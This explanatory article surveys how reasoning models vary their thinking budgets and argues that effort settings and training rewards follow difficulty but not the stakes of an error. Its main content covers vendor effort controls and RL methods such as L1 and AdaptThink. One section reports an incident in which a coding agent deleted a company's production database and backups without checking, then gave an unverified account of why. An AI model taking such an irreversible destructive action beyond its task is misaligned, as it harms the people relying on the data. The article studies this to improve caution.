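# Difficulty-adaptive thinking budgets in reasoning models and whether they track stakes

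## What is a thinking budget, and how do stakes differ from difficulty?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers or acts. Its thinking budget is the amount of reasoning it uses, or is allowed to use, on one request. Since 2024, developers have made this amount variable, so the same model can answer a simple question immediately and work on another for minutes. Nearly all methods for varying it give harder problems more thinking. People also slow down when a mistake would have serious consequences, even when the task is simple. There is much less research on whether reasoning models do the same.

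### What thinking tokens buy and what they cost

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and it computes each token from all the text before it. Thinking tokens are the ones it writes before the answer. Because they come first, the answer depends on them as well as on the question. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Efficiency to Adaptivity*, a survey of adaptive reasoning, express this as a sum over the reasoning traces that a model might write:

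p(y | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) · p(y | r, x)

The model samples a reasoning trace r given the prompt x, then samples an answer y given both. A good trace can make the right answer likely when it would have been unlikely given the prompt alone. In long multiplication, for example, a model that must answer immediately has to produce the first digit of the product before it has worked anything out, while a model with room to write the partial products can solve the problem in a series of small steps.

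By 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues had shown that language models solve more problems when a prompt leads them to write out intermediate steps. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced its first reasoning model, o1, gave early evidence that longer thinking helps a model trained to reason. On AIME, a qualifying exam for strong American high-school mathematicians, o1's accuracy rose smoothly with the computation it used when answering. OpenAI plotted computation on a logarithmic axis, so each step along it multiplies the amount used. On the 2024 exams, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, against 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model. This comparison isolates the effect of longer thinking less well than the curve does, because it also includes the effect of the extra training that taught o1 how to think. OpenAI credits that training with teaching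 o1 to correct its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change approach when one fails.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said at the launch of o1 that many tasks do not need reasoning and that the wait is sometimes not worth it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new o1 model thinks longer to give smarter answers*. The marginal gain of extra computation on a task is how much it raises the chance of success. This gain is zero for a question that the model already answers correctly every time.

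OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that the company hides thinking tokens from developers who use its programming interface but charges for them as output. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also charges for them as output. In a sample usage record in Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, 312 of 348 output tokens are thinking tokens, so they account for about nine tenths of the output charge. At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's launch price of $15 per million output tokens, the other 36 tokens would cost about a twentieth of a cent, while a request that used the model's full allowance of 128,000 tokens would cost $1.92. Thinking also takes time, because the model writes its tokens in sequence. AI Central's *The Thinking Dial*, a newsletter article from February 2026, gives 200 milliseconds for a query at low effort and 30 seconds or more for the same query at maximum effort, though these figures are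 best read as a rough illustration.

Variable thinking spread through the industry in about two years. In September 2024 OpenAI offered reasoning as a separate model, o1, which users switched to for hard problems before returning to GPT-4o for quick replies. In February 2025 Anthropic put both modes into one model and let developers cap its thinking tokens. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) calls it the first hybrid reasoning model on the market. OpenAI's GPT-5 followed in mid-2025 with a router that chose between quick and deep processing, as AI Central recounts. In February 2026 Google gave Gemini 3.1 Pro three thinking levels, and Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking with Claude Opus 4.6, which lets the model decide how long to think. By April 2026 Anthropic had stopped accepting hand-set token caps on its newest models, according to *Building with extended thinking*.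 By August OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, offered a common effort setting from "none" to "max".

The budget matters in a different way once a model acts as well as answers. An agent is a language model that uses tools to do things such as read files, run commands and send messages. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and plans again. An agent step is one decision in that loop, such as the decision to run a particular command. Current models from OpenAI and Anthropic can think between tool calls, so an agent that takes fifty steps can think for a long time, briefly or not at all at each one. The paper also distinguishes thoughts, which change only the agent's own store of information and can always be discarded by truncating the text, from actions, which may change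 the outside world in ways that truncating the text doesn't undo. Mistakes in thinking are therefore easiest to correct just before an action, which is why the length of thinking at that point is of interest.

### Two separate quantities

Difficulty is how likely the model is to get a task or step wrong, and stakes are how much harm or loss follows if it does. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measures both for a set of software bugs. A bug's difficulty is one minus the average success rate of 16 publicly documented AI systems, so a bug that four of the 16 can fix has a difficulty of 0.75. The paper calls stakes "consequence", defines it as "the deployment impact of an incorrect answer", and grades it from 0 to 2. Grade 0 covers cosmetic, formatting and documentation errors, grade 1 covers contained faults such as a crash in an unusual case, and grade 2 covers faults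 such as silent data corruption, security bypasses and irreversible deletion.

Difficulty and stakes depend on different facts. A bug is easier for a better model to fix, but a botched repair would do just as much harm, because the harm depends on who relies on the software and for what.

A pair of examples makes the separation concrete. Take first a hard combinatorics puzzle that somebody poses to a model for fun. The model may well fail, and if it does, nobody is worse off. Then take `DROP TABLE customers`, a one-line command in the database language SQL that deletes a table and everything in it. Any current model can write that line without a slip. If an agent runs it on a production database, the live one on which a business depends, when it should have run it on a test copy, the customer records are gone. Two further cases fill in the grid:

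| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Low difficulty** | Naming the capital of France in casual chat | Running a one-line command that deletes a production table |
| **High difficulty** | Solving a hard puzzle posed for fun | Moving a live payments database to a new structure without losing records |

A model that thinks in proportion to difficulty allocates its thinking sensibly when difficulty and stakes match. It thinks little about the capital of France and a great deal about the payments database. In the other two cases, difficulty and stakes differ. The puzzle is hard but low-stakes, so it gets long thinking that prevents no harm, though the user may appreciate it. The deletion is easy but high-stakes, and it gets almost no thinking.

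The deletion command may be easy to write, but deciding whether to run it can be hard if there is a real chance that the agent has the wrong table. A model that estimates its chance of error well would stop to check, but only if it detected that problem in a step that looks routine. In other cases, the chance of error really is tiny. If a trivia answer and a deletion each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, they are equally difficult, but preventing the error matters much more for the deletion.

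An incident in April 2026 comes close to the example. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single call to the cloud provider, and that PocketOS's customers lost reservations and new sign-ups. According to Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, the agent was working on a "routine task" and had run into a simple credential problem. When the founder questioned it afterwards, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. Landymore cautions that the account relies heavily on the agent's own diagnosis, and a model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence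 of what caused its behaviour. The case doesn't show whether longer thinking would have prevented the deletion. Other safeguards were also missing, since the cloud provider required no confirmation and the agent had found an access token with far broader permissions than anyone at the company knew.

He and colleagues compared difficulty and stakes across a larger sample, the 300 bug reports in the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. They labelled the consequences of each bug with three automated methods, and human annotators labelled 75 of the bugs. The rank correlation with difficulty, which is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated, lay between −0.11 and +0.05 for all four sets of labels, and none differed significantly from zero. For these bugs, then, a scheduler could infer almost nothing from the difficulty of a repair about how much harm a bad one would do. The bug reports are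 all requests to fix code, so the result may not hold for the commands that agents run, where some of the most destructive are also among the shortest.

### Irreversible actions, whole tasks and single steps

The stakes of a step depend largely on whether it can be undone. Zhai and colleagues sort agent actions into four classes. They call an action idempotent if it leaves the world unchanged, as reading a file or querying a database does. Reversible actions have an exact inverse; for example, an agent can delete a file it has created. Compensable actions have no inverse, but they can be repaired with some effort or expense, such as by sending a correction after a mistaken email or paying a fee to cancel a ticket. Irreversible actions, such as settling a payment or deleting unique data that has no backup, can't be repaired at all, or only with unacceptable effort or expense.

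Irreversibility and stakes are different. Deleting the only copy of a worthless scratch file is irreversible but harmless. An agent that shuts down a server for an hour may lose a good deal of business, even though the shutdown can be undone. Whether an action can be undone also depends more on its surroundings than on the command. PocketOS had backups, but they were on the same storage volume as the database and were deleted with it, according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*. Accounts differ even on whether that deletion was reversible. Landymore writes that the cloud provider restored all the data, while Techzine reports that several months of it could not be fully recovered. An agent that looks only at the text of its command cannot tell these situations apart.

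Stakes can also apply to a whole task or to a single action. He and colleagues give one label to a bug report and everything a system does to resolve it, while Zhai and colleagues classify single actions. The two levels can disagree. The PocketOS task was ordinary work in a test environment, and any sensible person grading it in advance would have called it low-stakes, yet one step in it was ruinous. Conversely, migrating a hospital's records is a high-stakes task in which most steps are harmless reads. A single budget for the whole task allows either too little thinking for the dangerous step or too much for the harmless ones.

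Grading stakes step by step can miss early errors that cause harm only later. Reading a configuration file changes nothing, but an agent that misreads it and wrongly concludes that it is in the test environment may later delete production data. The agent may therefore need to think carefully several steps before the irreversible one. How finely to grade stakes depends partly on how far ahead the agent, or whoever sets its budget, can foresee the consequences.

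### How the field defines adaptivity

Research on variable thinking has mostly proceeded without this second quantity. Wu and colleagues, whose survey first appeared in November 2025, define adaptive reasoning as a model's ability to vary how much it reasons with the features of each input, and the features that they name are difficulty and uncertainty. They then write the goal as an optimisation problem. In slightly simplified notation, a control function φ, which regulates how the model reasons about each input, should maximise the average over inputs x and reasoning traces r of

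P(r, x) − λ · C(r, x)

P is how well the model performs on the task, C is how much computation it uses, and λ sets how much performance each unit of computation must add to be worthwhile. When λ is high, the best policy is to think briefly. When λ is zero, the model may as well think for as long as thinking helps at all. The survey lists "cost-aware optimization" among the key properties of this objective, but "cost" here means computation, and the objective has no term for the consequences of being wrong.

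The formula allows a term for stakes. Someone could define P so that a botched deletion subtracts a thousand times more than a wrong trivia answer, and the same mathematics would then favour long thinking before deletions. Wu and colleagues instead connect P with feedback signals such as the model's confidence and intermediate rewards, and the methods they collect work accordingly. One of these halts the reasoning once the entropy of the model's candidate answers, a measure of how widely its probability is spread among them, falls below a threshold. A model that puts 99% of its probability on one answer has very low entropy and stops early, whether that answer is "Paris" or a command to delete a table.

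He and colleagues also conclude that the methods they review rank tasks by difficulty, uncertainty or the expected gain from more computation, and so treat all errors as equally serious. Developers' descriptions of their models suggest the same pattern. For example, Anthropic writes that Claude weighs "the complexity of the input" when it decides whether to think.

None of this proves that the resulting models ignore stakes. Their training text contains many warnings about destructive commands, so a model that recognises such a command may treat the step as complex and examine it at length, without having been rewarded for doing so. But it is about as easy to imagine that rewarding short reasoning on easy tasks teaches a model to be brief whenever a step looks routine, as a one-line deletion does. Experiments would have to test whether models that learn to allocate thinking by difficulty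 also allocate it by stakes.

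## What do effort settings and thinking modes control?

How long a model thinks about a request depends partly on settings a person chooses in advance and partly on habits the model learned in training. Each developer divides control between the two differently.

| Control | Who sets it | How binding it is | Stated criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort level (Claude) | Developer or user | Soft guidance | Complexity of the task, weighed against speed and cost |
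| Adaptive thinking (Claude) | The model, at each request | No fixed amount | Complexity of the input |
| Output limit (Claude and GPT models) | Developer | Hard cap | Cost |
| Reasoning effort (GPT models) | Developer | Soft guidance | Complexity, speed, cost and, at one level, the value of the task |
| Router (GPT-5 in ChatGPT) | Software that sits in front of the models | Picks a quick or a reasoning model | Type and complexity of the conversation, need for tools, explicit requests to think |
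| Thinking level (Gemini 3) | Developer | Soft guidance | Complexity, speed and cost |
| /think and /no_think (Qwen3) | User | An on-off switch that the model follows imperfectly | Whether the question needs extended reasoning |

### Claude's effort levels

Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels, which are low, medium, high, xhigh and max. If a developer doesn't set one in the request, the model uses its default, which is medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 and high on the other models. Anthropic calls the level "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a low level Claude still thinks about sufficiently hard problems, but less than it would at a higher level. A separate parameter, `max_tokens`, sets a hard cap on thinking and visible answer combined, and cuts off any response that reaches it. The cap applies to each request separately, so an agent that makes fifty requests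 can use up to fifty times the cap.

The effort levels differ first in how readily Claude thinks at all. According to Anthropic, Claude skips thinking for simple tasks at low effort and may skip it for simple queries at medium. It almost always thinks at high, always thinks deeply at xhigh, and always thinks with no constraint on depth at max. However, Anthropic says Claude can skip thinking at any level when a request only gives it the result of a tool call, and most steps in an agent's loop are requests of this kind. A command that deletes a database may well come right after a tool result, and a high effort setting doesn't guarantee that Claude will think before issuing it.

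Effort also affects more than thinking. At lower levels, Claude makes fewer tool calls, combines several operations into one call, and tends to act without first describing what it will do. At higher levels, it is more likely to explain its plan before acting. In *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, Hallie (2026), who works on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, adds that effort affects how many files Claude reads, how much it verifies, and how far it goes through a long task before returning to the user. She explains that the model receives the effort level as input alongside the prompt, and that Anthropic has trained it in how to behave at each level. On her account, the level sets how thorough and certain the model needs to be before it treats the task as done.

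That makes effort something like a confidence threshold, which could naturally vary with the stakes. But the developer sets one threshold, and it applies to harmless and dangerous steps alike until the developer changes it.

More effort also doesn't always mean more caution. Hallie writes that at low effort Claude would rather ask the user for context than use tokens to work something out, while at high effort it goes further before checking in. If the user can undo the task, they probably want Claude to go further. Before an irreversible action, asking the user may be safer, and by Hallie's description Claude is more likely to ask at low effort.

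At a given effort level, Claude decides at each request whether to think. According to Anthropic, the decision depends on the complexity of the input and whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer. Complexity serves as a clue to how much further reasoning would help, and sometimes it can even hurt. Anthropic warns Claude app users that a model may reach a correct answer, keep verifying it, and then abandon it. Complexity is therefore a sensible guide for someone who wants good answers quickly and cheaply.

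The criterion is less clear for an agent about to run a one-line deletion command. Deeper reasoning might improve the decision whether to run it, and Anthropic's wording doesn't exclude that decision from "the answer".

### OpenAI, Google and the GPT-5 router

OpenAI's reasoning effort setting works in much the same way. Its possible values are none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max, but a given model may not accept all of them. GPT-6 Astra, for example, rejects "none". OpenAI says that the setting "guides" the model, which still uses fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones within any level. Here too, a separate hard limit covers the thinking and the answer together. If a model reaches that limit while still thinking, the developer pays for the reasoning but receives no answer, so OpenAI recommends setting aside at least 25,000 tokens at first.

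OpenAI's advice on choosing a level is based mostly on the type of work and the tolerance for delay. OpenAI recommends "none" for voice applications and classification, low effort for customer support and drafting, medium for most work that involves planning and judgement, and high for hard reasoning and complex debugging. It recommends xhigh for uses including security and code review, and max for the most complex tasks. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models also have a "pro" mode, which does more work on each request at any effort level and is recommended for difficult tasks.

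The router that came with GPT-5 in August 2025 chose a mode for ChatGPT users who had not picked one themselves. OpenAI said at launch that the router based this choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as an instruction to think hard. Users could therefore get more thinking by asking for it, but otherwise had no say in what counted as complex. For Gemini 3, Google replaced the numerical token budgets of its previous generation with named thinking levels, which it described as relative allowances that don't guarantee a number of tokens. Anthropic made a similar change later, when its newest models stopped accepting manually set token caps. A named level gives developers less exact control than a token count, and the amount of thinking depends more on what the model has learned about when to think.

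### How well the off switch works

Open hybrid models have a coarser control that turns thinking on or off. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the user adds /think or /no_think to a question. Developers usually build such a switch by fine-tuning the model on examples with and without thinking, each marked with the matching command. With thinking off, the model leaves its reasoning block empty and answers immediately.

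Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, measured how completely the switch turns reasoning off. They ran Qwen3-8B in both modes on MATH500 (competition mathematics), the 2024 AIME exams, and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). For comparison, they also ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model of similar size with no thinking mode. Each cell below gives accuracy and average output length in tokens.

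| Problems | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 92.8%, 4,384 | 82.9%, 958 | 59.9%, 703 |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3%, 11,395 | 24.0%, 4,062 | 6.7%, 1,729 |
| GPQA | 59.1%, 7,451 | 47.9%, 1,365 | 30.2%, 775 |

Turning thinking off cut the output on the AIME problems by almost two thirds and accuracy by more than half. But the output was still 4,062 tokens, much longer than a direct answer and more than twice what the older model wrote. Some of it also reads like the reasoning that the user had turned off. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B produced "wait", "hmm" and similar words 646 times with thinking off, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct never did.

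How serious this leak is depends on the measure. Those 646 words are less than 1% of the 83,703 that the model produced with thinking on. But when Wang and colleagues had another language model judge the outputs of three Qwen3 models with thinking off, it found implicit reasoning in 92–100% of them. However, a prompt they reproduce tells the model to "reason step by step", so a model that writes out its working in the visible answer is following that instruction.

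Comparing two generations of a model also mixes the effect of hybrid training with everything else that changed between them. A cleaner test fine-tuned separate copies of one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 80,000 examples, either all direct answers or a mixture of direct answers and reasoning. On MATH500, the copy trained only on direct answers wrote 430 tokens on average and got 53% right, while the hybrid copy, with thinking off, wrote 2,971 tokens and got 77% right. On the AIME problems, the gap in length was much smaller, 583 tokens against 854, and neither copy used many hesitation words. Reasoning does leak into the hybrid copy's answers when thinking is off, but the amount varies between benchmarks.

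Wang and colleagues reduced it with a different training recipe, which used more direct answers, took the two kinds of answer from different questions, and taught reasoning first. This cut the length with thinking off on MATH500 from 1,085 tokens to 585. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also changed the network itself. Each layer of a language model normally has one feed-forward block, which processes each token's representation separately. The paper gave every layer two, one for each mode, and the user's command determined which was used for the whole response. On the AIME problems with thinking off, this version of Qwen3-4B wrote 4,101 tokens, against 8,665 for the same model trained without the change to the network, and its accuracy was 45% rather than 35%. The absolute lengths may not be reliable, because the group's two papers give very different figures (5,022 and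 12,506 tokens) for the standard Qwen3-4B on the same exam with thinking off.

An agent can benefit if the model still reasons a little with thinking turned off, since the model may catch an error the user did not expect. The more fully the setting stops reasoning, the more the user has to be right about which questions need no thought.

### Raising effort at a single step

In a long agent conversation, usually only a few steps are dangerous, so the obvious approach is to keep the effort setting low and raise it at those steps. Until recently this was expensive because of how providers save computation.

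At every step, the harness, the program that runs an agent's loop and carries out its tool calls, resends the whole conversation to the model. To avoid reprocessing all of it, providers use prompt caching, which stores the model's internal results for the text so far and reuses them if the next request begins with exactly the same tokens. The results for each token depend on all the tokens before it, so a change near the beginning makes the later results unusable. Anthropic's system writes the effort level into the prompt, so changing the level can invalidate the cached results from that point on.

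Anthropic uses three questions about the opening chapters of a novel to show that changing effort can cause a cache miss. The first request stored 3,546 tokens in the cache. The second kept the same effort and read all 3,546 back. The third lowered effort from high to medium, read none of them, and stored all 3,546 again. Each change causes only one miss. Anthropic explains for Claude Code that one turn is slower and costs more, and after that the new version is in the cache.

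A cache miss caused by changing the setting can still cost more than the extra thinking. Suppose that cached input costs a tenth of the normal input price, that output costs five times the normal price, and that an agent has built up a history of 200,000 tokens. Two thousand extra tokens of thinking before a deletion then cost as much as 10,000 tokens of uncached input, while the cache miss adds the equivalent of 180,000, or eighteen times as much. The developer may pay for a second miss on changing back if the old cache entry has expired.

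Anthropic therefore advised developers to keep one effort level throughout a conversation and to influence single turns by adding a sentence such as "Please think hard before responding." to the newest message, which leaves the earlier text unchanged. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* suggests changing effort when another operation will break the cache anyway, such as compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter one. This is a sensible way to save money, but when a history gets too long is unrelated to whether an agent is about to do something risky.

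On the newest models, developers can largely avoid losing the cache when they change effort partway through a conversation. Anthropic lets them do this on Claude Opus 5 and the 5.5 models, among others, by inserting a message that sets the new level and leaves the earlier text unchanged. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, which also sells access to Claude, offers the same feature in beta. The example in AWS's *Adaptive thinking* starts at high effort and drops to low for "A simpler follow-up question". OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes an equivalent configuration update, which raises effort for "difficult work" or lowers it for "routine follow-ups" and lasts until the next update. There are still limits. On Claude Haiku 5.5, for instance, Anthropic rejects a mid-conversation change of level if the developer has turned thinking off.

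Even with caching, the harness must set the effort level before the model responds, and the model thinks and chooses its command within the same response. The harness can therefore detect a deletion only after the model has finished thinking and written the command. It could then hold the command back and resend the conversation at a higher level, asking the model to review it. Or the developer could raise effort for a whole phase of work known to be risky, such as a release to customers. Both approaches require somebody to decide in advance what counts as dangerous, and the second would not have helped in the PocketOS case, where the work looked routine until the deletion.

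### Routine confirmations

Anthropic also suggests suppressing thinking on a turn by adding "Answer directly without deliberating." to the message. An agent harness, it writes, could add a phrase that encourages thinking at planning steps and the suppressing phrase "on routine confirmations". This makes sense for most of what an agent handles, because reasoning mistakes accumulate during planning, while a tool's report that it has saved a file needs little thought.

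"Confirmation" can also mean the exchange just before an action. An agent proposes to remove an old storage volume, the user or the harness approves, and the next response carries out the removal. If the harness adds the suppressing phrase to the approval, the model loses its last chance to notice that the volume also holds the backups. To the harness, this approval looks the same as approval to rename a file, because both are short messages with an obvious next step. Anthropic's word "routine" presumably excludes such cases, but it gives a harness no way to recognise them, and the most natural test, whether the turn is simple, would class them as routine.

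Anthropic tells developers to first run a representative sample of their traffic with and without the steering phrase and compare answer quality, cost and delay. This test will catch a general loss of quality but is much less likely to catch rare disasters. If one confirmation in a thousand is a mistaken deletion that a little thinking would have prevented, a sample of 200 confirmations has only an 18% chance of containing one. A developer who saw no difference in the sample could reasonably conclude that the steering phrase was safe. A harness could avoid relying on the sample for this by classifying each pending action and never suppressing thinking before an irreversible one.

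### Whether any of this advice mentions stakes

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, in their effort guidance, tells the model or the developer to set effort by how much harm an error would do. Anthropic describes workloads as latency-sensitive, cost-sensitive, intelligence-sensitive or capability-sensitive, but has no similar term for work in which mistakes would do serious harm. Its general rule is to adjust effort "based on task complexity", though several passages come closer to linking effort to harm.

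Among effort tables, OpenAI's comes closest to addressing stakes. OpenAI recommends medium effort when "quality and reliability matter", and high effort for, among other things, "high-value tasks where quality and intelligence matters more than latency". High-value tasks are often high-stakes too, since an analysis that guides a client's large investment is also costly to get wrong. But deleting an old database table has almost no value when it goes right, so a developer going by value would give it little effort, even though a mistake could do serious damage.

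Anthropic's advice lets users set effort according to stakes, though it doesn't mention stakes explicitly. Anthropic tells users of its app that the effort controls let them "spend more on the tasks you decide are worth it", and a user could decide by how much harm an error would do or by any other criterion. Hallie recommends departing from the default as a general preference based on one's domain or type of work, not task by task. A team that writes hospital software could follow this and run everything at high effort. That choice would be based on stakes, but coarsely, since a spelling correction would get the same setting as a change to drug doses. She also says that at the default level, Claude scales its token use to what most people would want for a task. If people want more care over dangerous tasks, training towards that target could indirectly make effort depend on stakes. However,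 she explains the settings in terms of hard and routine work and doesn't mention dangerous work.

The clearest counter-example comes from OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 and concerns behaviour closely related to effort. One sample prompt tells the model to carry on by itself with steps such as resolving conflicts between versions of code, unless they are "clearly destructive or irreversible". Another says that the model needs no permission for reversible tasks, and a third tells it not to write certain tests for "reversible, low-impact changes". Anthropic counts testing as part of effort, so the third prompt does tie some of the work to stakes. But OpenAI offers all three mainly to make the model pause less and test less, so they reduce care on low-stakes steps without adding any on high-stakes ones. The guide's advice on changing reasoning effort refers only to difficult work and routine follow-ups.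 A developer could use configuration updates to apply the reversibility test to thinking as well, but OpenAI doesn't suggest this in that advice.

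## How are models trained to decide how long to think?

An effort setting works only because the model learned in training how to respond to it, and a model that sets its own thinking time relies entirely on that training. Developers teach this mostly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each training question, a program scores them, and an update makes the tokens in high-scoring responses more likely and those in low-scoring responses less likely. A response's advantage determines how far the update pushes it up or down. Most of the methods below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. GRPO computes the advantage by subtracting the average score of all the responses to the same question from the response's score, then dividing by the standard deviation of that group's scores.

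The simplest score that teaches a model to be economical is

r = c − λ · n

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the number of tokens, and λ is the price of a token. If λ is one hundred-thousandth, then 1,000 extra tokens cost 0.01, and they pay for themselves only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than one percentage point. This score is the objective from Wu and colleagues' survey, with performance and computation replaced by two things that a program can count.

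### Training a model to hit a target length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) to think for as long as the prompt specifies. They added "Think for n tokens." to each question, with n drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and scored each response by

r = c − α · |n_target − n|

with α set to 0.0003. A correct answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens scores 0.7. One that misses by more than about 3,300 scores below zero, which is worse than a wrong answer of exactly the right length. On maths benchmarks the trained model's average length came within about 3% of the target, and on benchmarks outside maths it was 20–40% off.

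A second version, L1-Max, treats the number in the prompt as a ceiling. Its score is

r = c · clip(α · (n_target − n) + 0.5)

where clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. A correct answer exactly at the ceiling earns 0.5 and a shorter correct answer earns more, so the model has a reason to stop early on easy questions. Aggarwal and Welleck report that L1-Max often did better than the exact-length version with up to half the tokens. How far it adapts is less certain. When Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Budget Policy Optimization for Adaptive Reasoning*, tested it, L1-Max used 670 tokens on GSM8K (grade-school maths), 3,260 on MATH500 and 3,163 on the much harder AIME 2025 exam. It separated very easy problems from the rest but did not separate hard problems from harder ones. That may be because Aggarwal and Welleck's training never allowed more than about 4,000 tokens.

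Aggarwal and Welleck remark that a lower α "prioritizes correctness when it is critical", which is as close as L1 comes to accounting for stakes. But α has a single value for the whole training run, so lowering it affects every question. When the model is used, whoever writes the prompt chooses the target length, much as with an effort setting.

Commercial developers have used the same rewards. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the Korean company NAVER first trained its model with reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. It then trained the model for about 300 more steps with the exact-length reward and about 100 with the ceiling, choosing at random among five budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. NAVER says it wanted to control length because reasoning models are expensive to run.

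### Learning to skip thinking

L1 still needs someone to specify a length. *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a model to choose between thinking and answering immediately. In a pilot study on MATH500, whose problems come in five levels of difficulty, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answered each problem 16 times with thinking and 16 times with an empty thinking block. Skipping thinking gave about the same accuracy on levels 1 to 3 (slightly better on level 1) and much shorter answers.

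Their objective follows from that finding. The model should skip thinking as often as possible, provided that its average accuracy doesn't fall below that of the original model, which always thinks. A standard way to handle such a condition is to turn it into a term with a weight λ, so that training maximises the average of

skip + λ · (R − R_ref)

Here skip is 1 if the response contains no thinking and 0 otherwise, and R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. R_ref is the original model's success rate on the same question, which Zhang and colleagues estimate by sampling before training starts. Dividing by λ and writing δ for 1/λ gives the advantage that they use:

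A = δ · skip + R − R_ref

So δ is a bonus for not thinking. To find out when the model learns to collect it, take the average over many responses to one question. Write p_skip for the success rate without thinking, p_think for the rate with it, and p_ref for the original model's rate. Then the average advantages are

skipping: p_skip + δ − p_ref

thinking: p_think − p_ref

The two choices compete for the same probability, so the update makes skipping more likely only if its advantage is positive and larger than that of thinking. This gives the switching rule:

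p_skip + δ > p_ref and p_skip + δ > p_think

In other words, δ is the loss of accuracy that the trainer will accept on a question in return for no thinking at all.

At the start of training, a reasoning model never skips thinking, so it would have no skipped responses to learn from. Zhang and colleagues therefore force the first token so that half of the training responses skip thinking and half don't. When they trained the same model with ordinary GRPO, its average response length on MATH500 fell only to about 3,500 tokens and then rose again, while AdaptThink brought it below 2,000.

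They also varied δ for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table gives the share of problems on which the model skipped thinking, and the average change in accuracy and length from the original model across the three benchmarks.

| δ | Skipped, GSM8K | Skipped, MATH500 | Skipped, AIME 2024 | Accuracy (points) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.4% | 50.0% | 0.2% | +5.5 | −32.8% |
| 0.02 | 75.7% | 62.6% | 21.3% | +2.9 | −38.6% |
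| 0.05 | 86.9% | 76.8% | 40.4% | +2.4 | −53.0% |
| 0.1 | 91.7% | 90.4% | 83.5% | −0.5 | −64.5% |

Even with no bonus, the model learned to skip thinking on half of MATH500, since thinking gained it nothing on those problems. More surprisingly, the last row shows that the trained model skipped thinking on 83.5% of AIME problems, although before training, thinking raised accuracy there from 14.0% to 29.4%, more than a δ of 0.1 should offset. That average can hide problems the model fails whether or not it thinks, where the gap is zero and the rule favours skipping just as it does on trivial problems. AdaptThink's reward therefore follows the marginal gain from thinking, and it follows difficulty only where harder problems gain more from thinking.

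### A typo and a deleted table

Suppose a step in an agent's work succeeds 99% of the time without thinking and 100% of the time with it, and the trainer sets δ to 0.02. The original model always thinks, so its success rate is also 100%. The average reward is 0.99 + 0.02 − 1.00 = 0.01 for skipping thinking and 1.00 − 1.00 = 0 for thinking. Both conditions of the switching rule hold, so the policy learns to skip.

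For example, an agent might leave a typo 1% of the time when it corrects a heading in a document, and delete the production table 1% of the time when it means to delete a table from a test database.

| | Correcting a heading | Deleting a test table |
|---|---|---|
| What happens in the failed 1% | A typo | The company loses its customer records |
| R for a failure | 0 | 0 |
| Average advantage of skipping | +0.01 | +0.01 |
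| Average advantage of thinking | 0 | 0 |
| What the policy learns | Skip | Skip |

The advantages are identical because R depends only on whether the answer was right. If a wrong deletion lost k points where an ordinary error loses one, thinking would prevent an average loss of 0.01 × k points, which would exceed the bonus for any k above 2. Zhang and colleagues did not need this weighting because they trained only on maths problems.

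A severity-weighted reward would also have a sampling problem. AdaptThink samples 16 responses to each question, eight of them without thinking. If responses without thinking fail 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of the eight fails is about 8%. For the other 92% of questions, all eight succeed, so even a thousandfold penalty for failure is never applied. Over enough questions, failures appear at the right rate, but training then depends on rare, very large penalties, which make it noisy.

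### Choosing between two control tokens

In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) train a model to make the same kind of choice, but with a different reward. They first fine-tune a 1.5-billion-parameter model on pairs of long and short answers to the same question, each opening with a control token that names its style. They then use reinforcement learning to teach the model which control token to write. A correct short answer scores 1, a correct long answer scores 1 − γ, and any wrong answer scores −1.

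The switching rule for this reward comes out slightly differently. With the same symbols as before, a short answer earns 2 · p_skip − 1 on average and a long one earns (2 − γ) · p_think − 1, so short is better when

p_skip > (1 − γ/2) · p_think

In the deletion example, the model learns to skip thinking if γ is greater than 0.02. The expected penalty for a long answer is now proportional to the success rate, because the penalty applies only when the answer is correct. On a question that the model always fails, the reward is −1 either way, so the model has no reason to prefer one style.

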